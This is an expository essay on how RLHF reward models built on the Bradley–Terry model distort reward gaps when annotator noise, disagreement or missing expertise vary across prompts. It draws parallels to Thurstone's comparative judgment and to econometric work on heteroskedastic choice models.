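# How prompt-dependent annotator disagreement distorts the size of learned rewards

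## How people's choices become reward numbers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' outputs. Engineers use it for goals that nobody can put into a formula, such as a helpful tone or a sensible refusal. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can describe it. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

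A *prompt* is the text a model receives, either a single question or the conversation so far, and a *response* is a text it could send back. *Annotators*, often paid contractors, read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they think is better. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a *preference pair*. Engineers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward for a given response to a given prompt. The *policy* is the model that will talk to users. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the last step of RLHF shifts those probabilities towards responses with high rewards. OpenAI followed these steps to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports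 that the team hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on some 33,000 prompts.

### From votes to a reward gap

Annotators in this scheme only choose; they never supply the reward itself. The number comes from a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from their results. The *Bradley–Terry model* ties the chance of a preference to the difference between two rewards, the *reward gap*:

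P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Solving the formula for the reward gap gives the log-odds of the preference, which is the natural logarithm of the odds.

If 88 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 7.3, which is 2.0. With 73 votes for A the gap is 1.0, and with 62 votes it is 0.5. Each extra vote adds more to the gap as agreement grows, so going from 50 votes to 62 adds 0.5, while going from 88 to 98 adds almost 2.

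Training finds these gaps by minimizing a loss. For each recorded choice the loss is

−log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

which is small when the reward model already gives the winner a much higher reward and large when it has the order wrong. Each choice pushes the gap in the winner's favour, with a force equal to the probability that the model still gives to the opposite choice. In the pair with 88 votes for A, at a gap of 2.0, every vote for A pushes the gap up with force 0.12 and every vote for B pushes it down with force 0.88. Since 88 × 0.12 equals 12 × 0.88, the pushes cancel and the gap stays where it is.

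That balance requires all the votes, or at least their proportions. A *soft label* keeps the proportion by setting the training target for the pair to 0.88. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the logistic loss with such a label equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the annotators' win rate and the predicted one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the best fit reproduces the win rate. Entering the 100 votes as 100 separate training examples gives the same best fit.

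A *hard label* records only the winner. When the makers of a dataset take a majority vote, a pair that split annotators 88 to 12 and a pair that split them 62 to 38 both get the label "A". For either pair alone, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, however large the gap becomes. The rest of the data and the point at which training stops keep the gap finite. Halpern and colleagues note that the builders of many prominent systems reduced their annotators' votes to majority labels and discarded the proportions as noise.

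### What the size of a gap does

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices on that prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift also leaves the best policy in the last step of RLHF unchanged. Engineers can set the zero point anywhere, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that answers written by their own contractors scored zero on average. A reward of 3 on a cooking prompt and a reward of 1 on a legal prompt therefore don't show that the cooking answer is better.

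Multiplying all rewards by a constant changes the predicted preferences. Doubling a reward gap of 1.0 raises the predicted probability that the higher-reward response is chosen from 73% to 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) calls Bradley–Terry rewards "scale-free" because preferences depend only on differences. That seems to be a slip, since depending only on differences means that the same constant can be added to every reward without changing the predictions.

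A reward model can therefore rank two responses correctly and still get the size of the gap between their rewards wrong. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the size need not matter, because a reward model exists to identify good responses, and any transformation of the true reward that preserves the order can do that. They are right about systems that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. But RLHF usually weighs the reward against a penalty, so the size of the gap affects the result.

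The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen. A policy that chases reward without restraint wanders off to strange responses that the reward model overrates, or collapses onto a single answer. Engineers therefore keep a copy of the policy from before this stage, the *reference model*, and train the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

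The second term is the *KL penalty*, and its coefficient β sets how dearly the policy pays for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution to this problem. The ideal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (A prompt-wide shift multiplies every response by the same factor, so the rescaling removes it.) For two responses to the same prompt this means

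policy odds of A over B = reference odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. With β = 1, a reward gap of 2.0 leads to odds of about 7.4 to 1, so A comes up in 88% of the cases where the policy gives one of the two. With a gap of 0.5, A comes up in 62%. These rates match the annotators' vote shares. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, the gap of 0.5 yields 88%, and the gap of 2.0 yields odds of nearly 3,000 to 1. A ranks above B in both pairs, but the policies differ a great deal. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, errors that look minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

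*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They rearranged the solution so that the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when two responses are compared, and the remaining difference goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, so training on preference pairs adjusts the policy directly. The policy thus contains an implicit reward model. DPO is simpler to implement, but it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

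### The noise inside the formula

Why should choices follow a logistic curve at all? The usual justification is a *random-utility* story. Each response has a true value, v. An annotator who reads it forms an impression of that value with some error in it, does the same for the other response, and picks whichever impression is higher. When the errors follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A works out as

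P(A preferred to B) = σ((v_A − v_B) / s)

Here s is the *noise scale*: it measures how widely the errors spread. The Bradley–Terry model is this formula with s set to 1.

Sun and colleagues point out that applying the model to annotators means assuming that every response has a fixed true value and that the difference between an annotator's two errors follows the same standard logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of responses. They also note that the noise scale, s, can be absorbed into the values. If s is the same everywhere, this only sets the unit in which rewards are measured. But if s is larger for a dispute about abortion than for a question about the capital of France, the abortion prompt gets a smaller reward gap for the same true difference in value.

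The worry is much older than language models. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a theory of how people compare things such as weights, handwriting samples or children's drawings. An observer's impression of a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and Thurstone called the standard deviation of these fluctuations its discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen has a large one. With S for the value of each specimen, d for its dispersion and ρ for the correlation between the two fluctuations, the law reads

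S_1 − S_2 = x × √(d_1² + d_2² − 2ρ d_1 d_2)

where x is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the share of votes for specimen 1. The vote share supplies x alone; to get from x to a difference in value one must know the dispersions. Thurstone worked through five cases of increasing simplicity. In Case III the dispersions may differ freely. In Case V they are all equal, and the difference in value is just a constant times x. Put a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and Case V is in essence the Bradley–Terry model. Thurstone allowed it for rough work but added that nobody should assume equal dispersions "without experimental test", and he later devised a criterion for deciding between Case III and Case V on a given set of data.

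Thurstone's companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, has an example that applies almost unchanged to reward learning. Judges compare three handwriting specimens. B and C are equally good on average and both are better than A, but C is hard to evaluate and opinions of it vary widely. Thurstone estimated that perhaps 90 or 95% of the judges would prefer B to A but only 70 or 80% would prefer C to A, even though the true differences are identical. Unequal differences can also produce equal percentages. In another of his examples, 71% of judges prefer the better specimen in each of two comparisons, although the dispersions he assumed make one difference 1.5 times as large as the other.

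Thurstone could hope to estimate the dispersions because his judges compared every specimen with every other. Even in one of his simplified cases, he needed at least four specimens, which give six comparisons for six unknowns. Most preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons, as Sun and colleagues point out. They contrast this with a public leaderboard that compared 130 chatbots 1.7 million times, or over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. InstructGPT was a partial exception, because Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons, though these are highly correlated. When a prompt has one pair judged by one annotator, there is no vote share to observe, and the reward model has to infer it from similar prompts elsewhere in the data.

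### Why annotators disagree

Random-utility models put every kind of disagreement into the error term. This disagreement has quite different causes, four of which matter here.

*Carelessness or difficulty* covers slips by annotators who would agree given more time or attention. An annotator may skim a long answer, or two answers may be so close that the choice is nearly random. The same person may choose differently the next day. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports that annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

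*Split tastes* are stable differences in what people want, and prompts that provoke them are *contested*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected real examples in *Diverging Preferences*. One user asked for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and choosing the better of two nonsense poems is a matter of taste. Another asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government; one response refused and the other complied enthusiastically. Having annotators look again would not resolve such disagreements, because each would make the same choice.

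Annotators can interpret an ambiguous prompt differently. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and another printed a database command line and waited for input. Both responses make sense. Annotators who disagree about which is better may have the same tastes, and they might agree if the prompt were clearer.

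Expertise-heavy prompts are hard to judge because annotators may lack the necessary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues include a question about finding a generator of the integers modulo n under multiplication, to which one response offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a method for listing prime numbers. Anyone who knows number theory will see the mistake, but other annotators may still be guessing after careful rereading, or may be swayed by the more confident style.

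Other researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently. Xu and Jurgens cite a scheme for offensive-language data with the categories sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, which is close to the one used here. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses an earlier scheme that includes annotators' background knowledge and unclear guidelines, though unclear guidelines can contribute to any of the four causes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes only between noise that hides a true label and disagreement that comes from people's own beliefs and experience.

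The Bradley–Terry model does not distinguish annotators' mistakes from real disagreement. If 73% of annotators choose A over B, the reward gap is 1.0 whether everyone would prefer A on reflection and some chose B by mistake, or 73% firmly want A and 27% just as firmly want B. Only the first case has a single true value around which the errors scatter. Thurstone had already noticed this problem when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe as long as prejudices for or against some feature of the specimens did not split the group.

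## Why a noisier prompt gets a smaller reward gap

Suppose, to begin with, that annotators agree about what makes a response good. Whenever two of them choose differently, one has made an error, and prompts differ only in how large the errors tend to be. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn this into a model by giving each prompt its own noise scale. Statisticians call such a model *heteroskedastic*, meaning that the spread of the errors changes from case to case. In the random-utility story, an annotator's impression of response A to prompt x becomes

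impression of A = r(x, A) + q(x) × ε_A

Here r(x, A) is the true reward, q(x) is the prompt's noise scale, and ε_A and ε_B are the errors for A and B, drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution. The annotator picks A when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than Δr(x)/q(x), where Δr(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the true reward gap.

How likely is that? A standard Gumbel error falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)). Averaging over the possible values a of ε_A, and substituting w = e^(−a), gives

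P(ε_B < ε_A + t) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−w(1 + e^(−t))) dw = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) = σ(t)

and with t = Δr(x)/q(x) the model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δr(x) / q(x))

Now fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to these choices. Assume for the moment that the fit is unrestricted, so that each pair can have whatever reward gap g suits it best, and that enough annotators vote for the share choosing A to equal its probability p. The best fit reproduces the vote share, so σ(g) = p. But p is σ(Δr(x)/q(x)), and σ never takes the same value twice. The learned gap is therefore

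g = Δr(x) / q(x)

This ratio is the *standardized gap*. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate parameter for the noise scale, so the noise changes the size of the learned reward. Soft labels don't fix this. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that soft labels preserve the disagreement, but that the model can still express it only by shrinking the gap.

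Suppose the true reward gap between the better and worse response is 2 on each of three prompts. The first is a short question that annotators judge easily, with a noise scale of 1. The second asks for long technical advice and has a noise scale of 2. The third is so muddled that annotators are close to guessing, and its noise scale is 4. The better responses win 88%, 73% and 62% of the votes, respectively, and the learned gaps are 2, 1 and 0.5.

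All three predicted win rates are exactly right. The rankings are right too, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Neither the training loss nor a count of correctly ranked pairs would therefore reveal the distortion. It matters when someone uses the gap to measure how much better one response is. In the ideal policy, the odds of A over B depend on the gap divided by β, which is now Δr(x)/(q(x)β). On the muddled prompt, the policy behaves as if the KL penalty were four times as strong. Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it uses the same loss.

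### What the votes cannot separate

It is tempting to think that more data would fix this. Pick any positive function c(x), which may take a different value on every prompt, and replace r(x, A) by c(x) r(x, A) for every response and q(x) by c(x) q(x). The true gap on prompt x becomes c(x)Δr(x), the noise scale becomes c(x)q(x), and

c(x)Δr(x) / (c(x)q(x)) = Δr(x) / q(x)

Every choice probability on every prompt stays the same, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two cases, however many annotators there are. In statistical terms, a prompt's noise scale is not *identifiable* from binary choices.

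Suppose annotators skim two long medical answers at the end of a shift, and 62% vote for the one that is considerably safer. The true gap could be 2, with a noise scale of 4. The same vote could come from two birthday greetings, one slightly warmer, that annotators read with care, if the true gap is 0.5 and the noise scale is 1. The reward model gives both pairs a gap of 0.5. Economists who analyse choice surveys know this ambiguity well.

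Thurstone's solution, comparing every specimen with every other, fails when the noise scale belongs to the whole prompt. It worked for him because each specimen had its own dispersion, so a hard-to-judge specimen produced odd results against several others. Ten responses to one prompt allow 45 comparisons, but every one yields a gap divided by the same q(x), so the results don't reveal q(x).

Fang and colleagues analyse the model closer to Thurstone's, in which each response has its own mean reward and its own spread. Enough comparisons can show that one response has a wider spread than another. But Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and spreads by the same constant leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

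As *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, the Bradley–Terry model can identify the values of a fixed set of items up to an added constant if the comparisons link them all, so that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Preference data for language models lack these links between prompts, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. *ResponseRank* makes a similar point about domains: if annotators compare responses only within a domain such as code, there is no basis for comparing utilities across domains. When the noise scale of each prompt is also unknown, each prompt's rewards have their own unit as well as their own zero.

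*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a noise scale of one among the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions. For a single prompt, this assumption only sets the unit in which reward is measured. Across many prompts, it sets a separate unit for each one, but the policy training that follows treats all these units as the same.

I think the learned gap for the medical answers is too small, even though the votes can't distinguish them from the birthday greetings, because the reward is meant to capture more than people's choices. Someone who thinks preference consists only of choices would object that 0.5 is the right gap for both.

 

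A reward model is supposed to measure how much better one answer is for the person who reads it, and a dangerous medical answer is just as harmful when tired annotators miss the danger. We can't tell from the votes alone that a gap is too small, so we need another kind of evidence. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for *cardinal* feedback, meaning judgments of how much better a response is, not only which is better.

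### When annotators want different things

Noise of this kind shrinks a gap but cannot reverse it. Stable differences in taste can. Suppose that 60% of annotators value A above B by 2, while the other 40% value B above A by 4, and that everyone chooses with a noise scale of 1. The share of votes for A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536

so A wins with 53.6%, and the learned gap is +0.14. The average value of A over B is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. By that standard B is the better response, and the reward model prefers A.

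This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. An annotator who prefers B by 4 already votes for it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can barely raise that rate. If the minority preferred B by 400, A's share would fall only to 52.8%. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, make the general point that single votes from many people reveal the average of their choice probabilities, while average utility depends on the size of the gaps. Because the curve bends, the two averages can favour different responses.

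A better algorithm wouldn't help, because different populations can produce the same vote share. If everyone preferred A by 0.14, A would also get 53.6% of the votes, and in that case A really would be better on average. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices alone cannot identify the average preference of a varied group of anonymous annotators.

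*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that learned rewards rank responses by *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, rather than by the average. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative drawn at random from the whole set. The theorem allows for *hidden context*, the paper's term for anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or interpretation of the instructions.

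The proof is short. At the best fit, the loss has zero slope with respect to the reward of each response a, which works out as

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. (Comparing a with itself adds one half to each side.) The left side is the same increasing function of r_a for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any reward.

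When a prompt has only two responses, as in most preference datasets, the Borda count is the share of votes, and the sign of the learned gap follows the majority. With three responses, one can get a higher reward than another that the majority prefers to it. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2. The same 60% majority prefers a to both b and c, but 90% prefer b to c, which raises b's Borda count to 0.60, against 0.57 for a. Solving the equations above gives b a reward about 0.15 higher than a's, although a has the higher average value and wins both of its head-to-head votes.

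In one example, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their votes train the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for them but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Average value isn't necessarily a better target than the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is equivalent to replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the alternatives, then averaging. Percentiles reduce the influence of extreme utilities, which hurts the low-income students in their example. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

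According to the paper, ranking by Borda count gives the same order as ranking by average value if hidden context adds an independent error to each response and all the errors have the same distribution. A noise scale shared by all responses to a prompt meets that condition within the prompt, which is why it left the order intact in the first example.

Noise that affects only particular responses can change how they rank relative to their average values. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half of the people value an option above 0.8 at twice its number and the other half value it at zero, so its average value is still its number. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda count, under which option 0.9 scores no higher than option 0.4 despite its higher average value.

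Ambiguous prompts fit the same mathematics. *MiCRo* (2025) describes preferences as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ_k w_k(x) σ(Δr_k(x))

In *MiCRo*, each k is a group of people, but it can equally be a way of reading the prompt. In the earlier example of the user who asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, 70% of annotators might expect it to behave like a command line and give a reward 2 higher to the response that does so. The other 30% might expect a server that introduces itself and favor the other response by 2. The command-line response would then get 65% of the votes, and the learned gap would be 0.63. If the readings were split evenly, the learned gap would be zero, the same as for two responses that nobody can tell apart, even though no annotator is indifferent. A clearer prompt would restore a gap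 of 2 in favor of one response or the other.

Annotators can also have the same preferences but use the rating scale differently. *PEBS* (2026) notes that the usual loss doesn't account for who cast each vote, so it can't separate differences in annotators' rating habits from differences in reward. The learned reward then fits an average annotator who may not resemble any real one.

### When most annotators miss the mistake

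Missing knowledge is the most damaging of the four causes because annotators who lack it still vote. If they guessed at random, they would only add noise. Suppose one answer to a number theory question is correct, its true reward is 2 higher than the other answer's, and 30% of annotators can tell which is correct. If the other 70% choose at random, the correct answer gets 61% of the votes and the learned reward gap is 0.47, as if all annotators understood the question but had a noise scale of about 4.3.

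In practice, people who can't check an answer judge what they can see. Let the wrong answer be better written, by an amount that is worth 0.5 to everyone. Annotators who spot the mistake prefer the correct answer by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and those who don't prefer the wrong one by 0.5. The correct answer's share is

0.3 × σ(1.5) + 0.7 × σ(−0.5) = 0.3 × 0.818 + 0.7 × 0.378 = 0.510

and its learned gap is about 0.04, against 1.5 if informed judges alone had voted. A modest difference in style has wiped out nearly all the credit for being right.

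When 20% of annotators are informed, the correct answer is preferred only 46.6% of the time, and the learned gap is −0.14. The gap turns negative when the informed share falls below about 28%. Below that share, the error consistently favors the wrong answer, so no choice of noise scale can describe it. Adding more annotators from the same pool would only make the estimate of this wrong preference more precise.

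The four causes therefore affect the reward differently. Careless mistakes on a prompt shrink all its reward gaps by the same factor. When annotators have different tastes or interpret the prompt differently, the gap shifts towards the majority's preference, however strongly the minority feels. When annotators lack knowledge, the gap shifts towards whatever is easy to see. A learned gap near zero could result from any of the four.

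### What a majority vote changes

So far every vote has counted, but many datasets keep only the majority's choice, which changes the size of the gaps again. If each of three annotators prefers A with probability p, the chance that at least two of them do is p²(3 − 2p). The reward model then fits this probability instead of p. The results for the three prompts with a true gap of 2 are as follows.

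| Noise scale | Share preferring A | Learned gap, all votes | Chance that A wins a majority of three | Learned gap, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 2.0 | 96% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.0 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.5 | 68% | 0.75 |

Majority voting among three annotators makes every reward gap larger, because the panel is more reliable than a single member, but it does not undo the shrinkage on noisier prompts. The gap for the clearest prompt is four times the gap for the noisiest before voting and 4.2 times after. With panels of five, the ratio would be about 4.5.

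*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out the effect for a logistic model that uses one set of weights for all examples. The model recovers the true weights when trained on every individual label. If it is trained on the majority label of m annotators instead, its weights are in the right proportions but too large, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of m. As in the table, this happens because the model matches the reliability of the panel. In the paper's experiments, on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, models trained on majority labels gave badly calibrated probabilities and made more classification errors than models trained on individual labels.

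Inflating the reward gap equally on all prompts would do little harm, because engineers could offset it with a larger β. But when panels differ in size, the inflation varies between prompts and adds a distortion of its own. With five votes and a majority rule, the noisiest prompt in the table gets a gap of 0.95, close to what a single annotator per pair would produce on prompts with half the noise.

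Cheng and colleagues find that majority labels have an advantage when the assumed curve between reward gaps and votes is wrong. In that case, a model trained on all the labels eventually stops gaining accuracy from extra annotators, while one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. Majority labels help the model learn the proportions of the weights, which determine rankings, but not the size of the gaps.

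When the majority is wrong, voting makes the error larger. In the number theory example with 20% informed annotators, using panels of three changes the gap from −0.14 to −0.21, and a panel of 101 would pick the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time.

### From the algebra to a trained network

In the derivation, every pair had its own gap and an unlimited number of votes, but real reward models have neither. Khorasani and colleagues counted the response pairs in two public Nvidia datasets after removing ties. They found a single pair of distinct responses for 6,764 of 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3.

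With few votes per pair, an unrestricted fit would fail because the reward gap it gives, which Aiyer and Shao show is the logarithm of wins over losses, is infinite when the vote is unanimous. Five annotators would be unanimous 53% of the time on the clearest of the three prompts and 10% of the time on the noisiest. For unanimous pairs, a soft label is the same as a hard one.

A neural network avoids the breakdown because it shares parameters across prompts, which lets it estimate the win rate on one prompt from votes on similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that such a network, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, approaches the true choice probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that these probabilities vary smoothly with the network's input features and that training gets close to the best possible fit. If the network reaches the true probabilities, its reward gaps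 fully reflect the noise scale, as the algebra at the start of this section shows.

But a network can absorb only the noise it can predict. Suppose the clearest and noisiest prompts are equally common and the network cannot distinguish them. It would fit their pooled win rate of 75% and give both a gap of 1.1. With full absorption, the gaps would match each prompt's own votes, at 2 for the clear prompts and 0.5 for the noisy ones. Pooling would therefore more than double the gap for the noisy prompts and nearly halve it for the clear ones.

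Some evidence suggests that networks detect differences between kinds of prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers meant to hide the standard from the reward models, but the models inferred it from the prompts, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

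Hostile prompts are easier to recognize than prompts that annotators will find hard to judge, and noise may vary in ways that a prompt's text does not reveal. Absorption is therefore a prediction about trained reward models, and it could hold only partly. If it holds, reward gaps should be smaller on prompts where annotators disagree more, even for response pairs with the same true difference in quality.

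## What economists learned about unequal noise in choice data

Economists met the same confound long before anyone trained a reward model. They study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a citizen votes or an employer answers an application, and one of their standard tools is the *probit* model. It works like the logistic model but uses a normal curve:

P(yes) = Φ(xβ / σ)

Here x lists the measured features of a case, β holds the weight of each feature, σ is the noise scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The usual probit model, like the Bradley–Terry model, sets the noise scale to 1 for every case.

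Linear regression predicts a quantity such as income. If incomes are harder to predict in some regions than in others, the estimated weights are still right on average, and only their margins of error are wrong. Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches showed in *Specification Error in Probit Models* (1985) that in probit, unequal error variance biases the weights themselves, and collecting more data does not remove the bias.

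Economists also showed that omitting a relevant feature biases the weight on another feature even when the two are uncorrelated, as recounted in *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016). The omitted feature becomes part of the error. If it is normally distributed and has the same variance as the original error, the noise scale grows by a factor of √2 and the remaining weights shrink by 29%. Reward models always omit something that affects annotators' choices, at least the annotator's identity.

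The harm from unequal noise depends on what the noise varies with. Ginker and Lieberman (2016), in *Robustness of Binary Choice Models to Conditional Heteroscedasticity*, studied noise that varies independently of the features, as the volatility of share prices might. They argue that ignoring this variation multiplies every estimated weight by the same positive number, so the model still predicts the same winner. In their simulations with 5,000 observations, the estimates for true weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9 were all about 72% of the true values. The simulated features were normally distributed, which favours equal shrinkage across weights. With less regular data, the shrinkage may be only roughly proportional.

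When noise varies with the features, estimates can show effects that don't exist. Neumark (2011), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, discusses experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent group. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had shown in 1993 that these experiments can find discrimination where there is none, in either direction, if the qualities missing from the application vary more in one group than in the other. Suppose every application falls one unit below an employer's threshold, and the missing qualities have a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. Then 16% of the first group and 31% of the second would pass the threshold, although the two groups are equally good on average. If every application were one unit above the threshold, the figures would be 84% and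 69%, and the first group would seem favoured.

This particular reversal does not occur in preference pairs when the noise affects both responses equally, because annotators compare the responses with each other rather than with a fixed threshold.

### Testing for equal tastes

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* notes that the scale of the noise is irrelevant as long as nobody compares weights across groups. But market researchers routinely make such comparisons, and Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere (1993) showed that two groups with identical tastes get different logit weights if one group's choices are noisier.

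In a hypothetical example, commuters in two cities choose between trains that differ in fare and travel time. The estimated weights are −1.0 per euro and −0.10 per minute in the first city, and −0.5 and −0.05 in the second. Commuters in both cities would pay 6 euros to save an hour, and twice as much noise in the second city would explain why its weights are half as large, even if people there care just as much about money and time. If the second city's weights were −0.5 and −0.10 instead, an hour would be worth 12 euros there, and no difference in noise could explain that.

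Swait and Louviere turned this reasoning into a test. The analyst first fits a separate model to each dataset and adds up the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit. The analyst then multiplies all the features in one dataset by a trial factor, pools the two datasets and fits one set of weights to both, repeating this with different factors to find the best fit. If the best pooled model fits nearly as well as the separate models, the data are consistent with equal tastes. In that case, the analyst fixes the factor at 1 and checks whether the fit gets significantly worse, which would mean that the noise differs.

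*Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives’ names influence stated choice outputs?* (2017) applied this procedure to four datasets on how people choose to travel. The researchers varied whether the travel options had names, both in designing the choices and in presenting them. One set of tastes fitted all four datasets, but requiring equal noise as well lowered the log-likelihood from −3,028.4 to −3,034.6. Twice that difference is 12.4, well above the 7.82 threshold for statistical significance. The names affected how consistently people chose, with no sign of an effect on their tastes.

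The test requires at least two weights per dataset. With only one, some factor will always turn the first estimate into the second if they have the same sign, so there is nothing to test. A prompt with one pair of responses has the same problem, because its votes provide only one number.

Even with several weights, the test can wrongly indicate that two groups have the same tastes. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 pairs of samples in which one group followed a consistent rule and the other chose at random. They found that an analyst could make this error because a scale factor close to zero shrinks any set of tastes to almost nothing. The same problem arose in a real survey of 318 people about how to compensate for harm to shorebirds, once the researchers had separated out 68 respondents who seemed to have answered at random. Similarly, if annotators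 guess on a prompt, their votes are consistent with any values.

### Making the noise depend on measured features

Rather than compare two groups, an analyst can let the noise vary from case to case. The political scientists Michael Alvarez and John Brehm did this in *American Ambivalence Towards Abortion Policy* (1995), with a *variance equation* for the noise scale of each respondent i:

σ_i = exp(z_i γ)

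The list z_i contains features that might make answers noisier, and γ holds their weights. The exponential keeps the noise scale positive. If a feature has a γ of 0.7, each additional unit of it doubles the noise. The equation has no constant term, since the data reveal only how noisy one case is relative to another. The probability of a yes becomes

P(yes) = Φ(x_i β / exp(z_i γ))

and the analyst estimates β and γ together.

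Alvarez and Brehm analysed seven survey questions about whether abortion should be legal in circumstances such as rape or poverty. They expected respondents with strong reasons on both sides to be harder to predict, and this was true for five of the seven questions. The noise interested them most because it seemed to reveal people who were torn rather than indifferent.

Unpredictable answers can also come from ignorance. Alvarez and Brehm (1997), in *Are Americans Ambivalent Towards Racial Policies?*, concluded that the variability of opinion on racial policy came from uncertainty, not ambivalence. Contested prompts differ from prompts that require expertise in a similar way, and features such as annotators' knowledge of the subject could help tell them apart. But each respondent answers a survey question only once, so the variance equation measures how badly the analyst's features predict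 the answers. Two people with firm, opposite views would also look noisy if nothing in the survey explained their disagreement.

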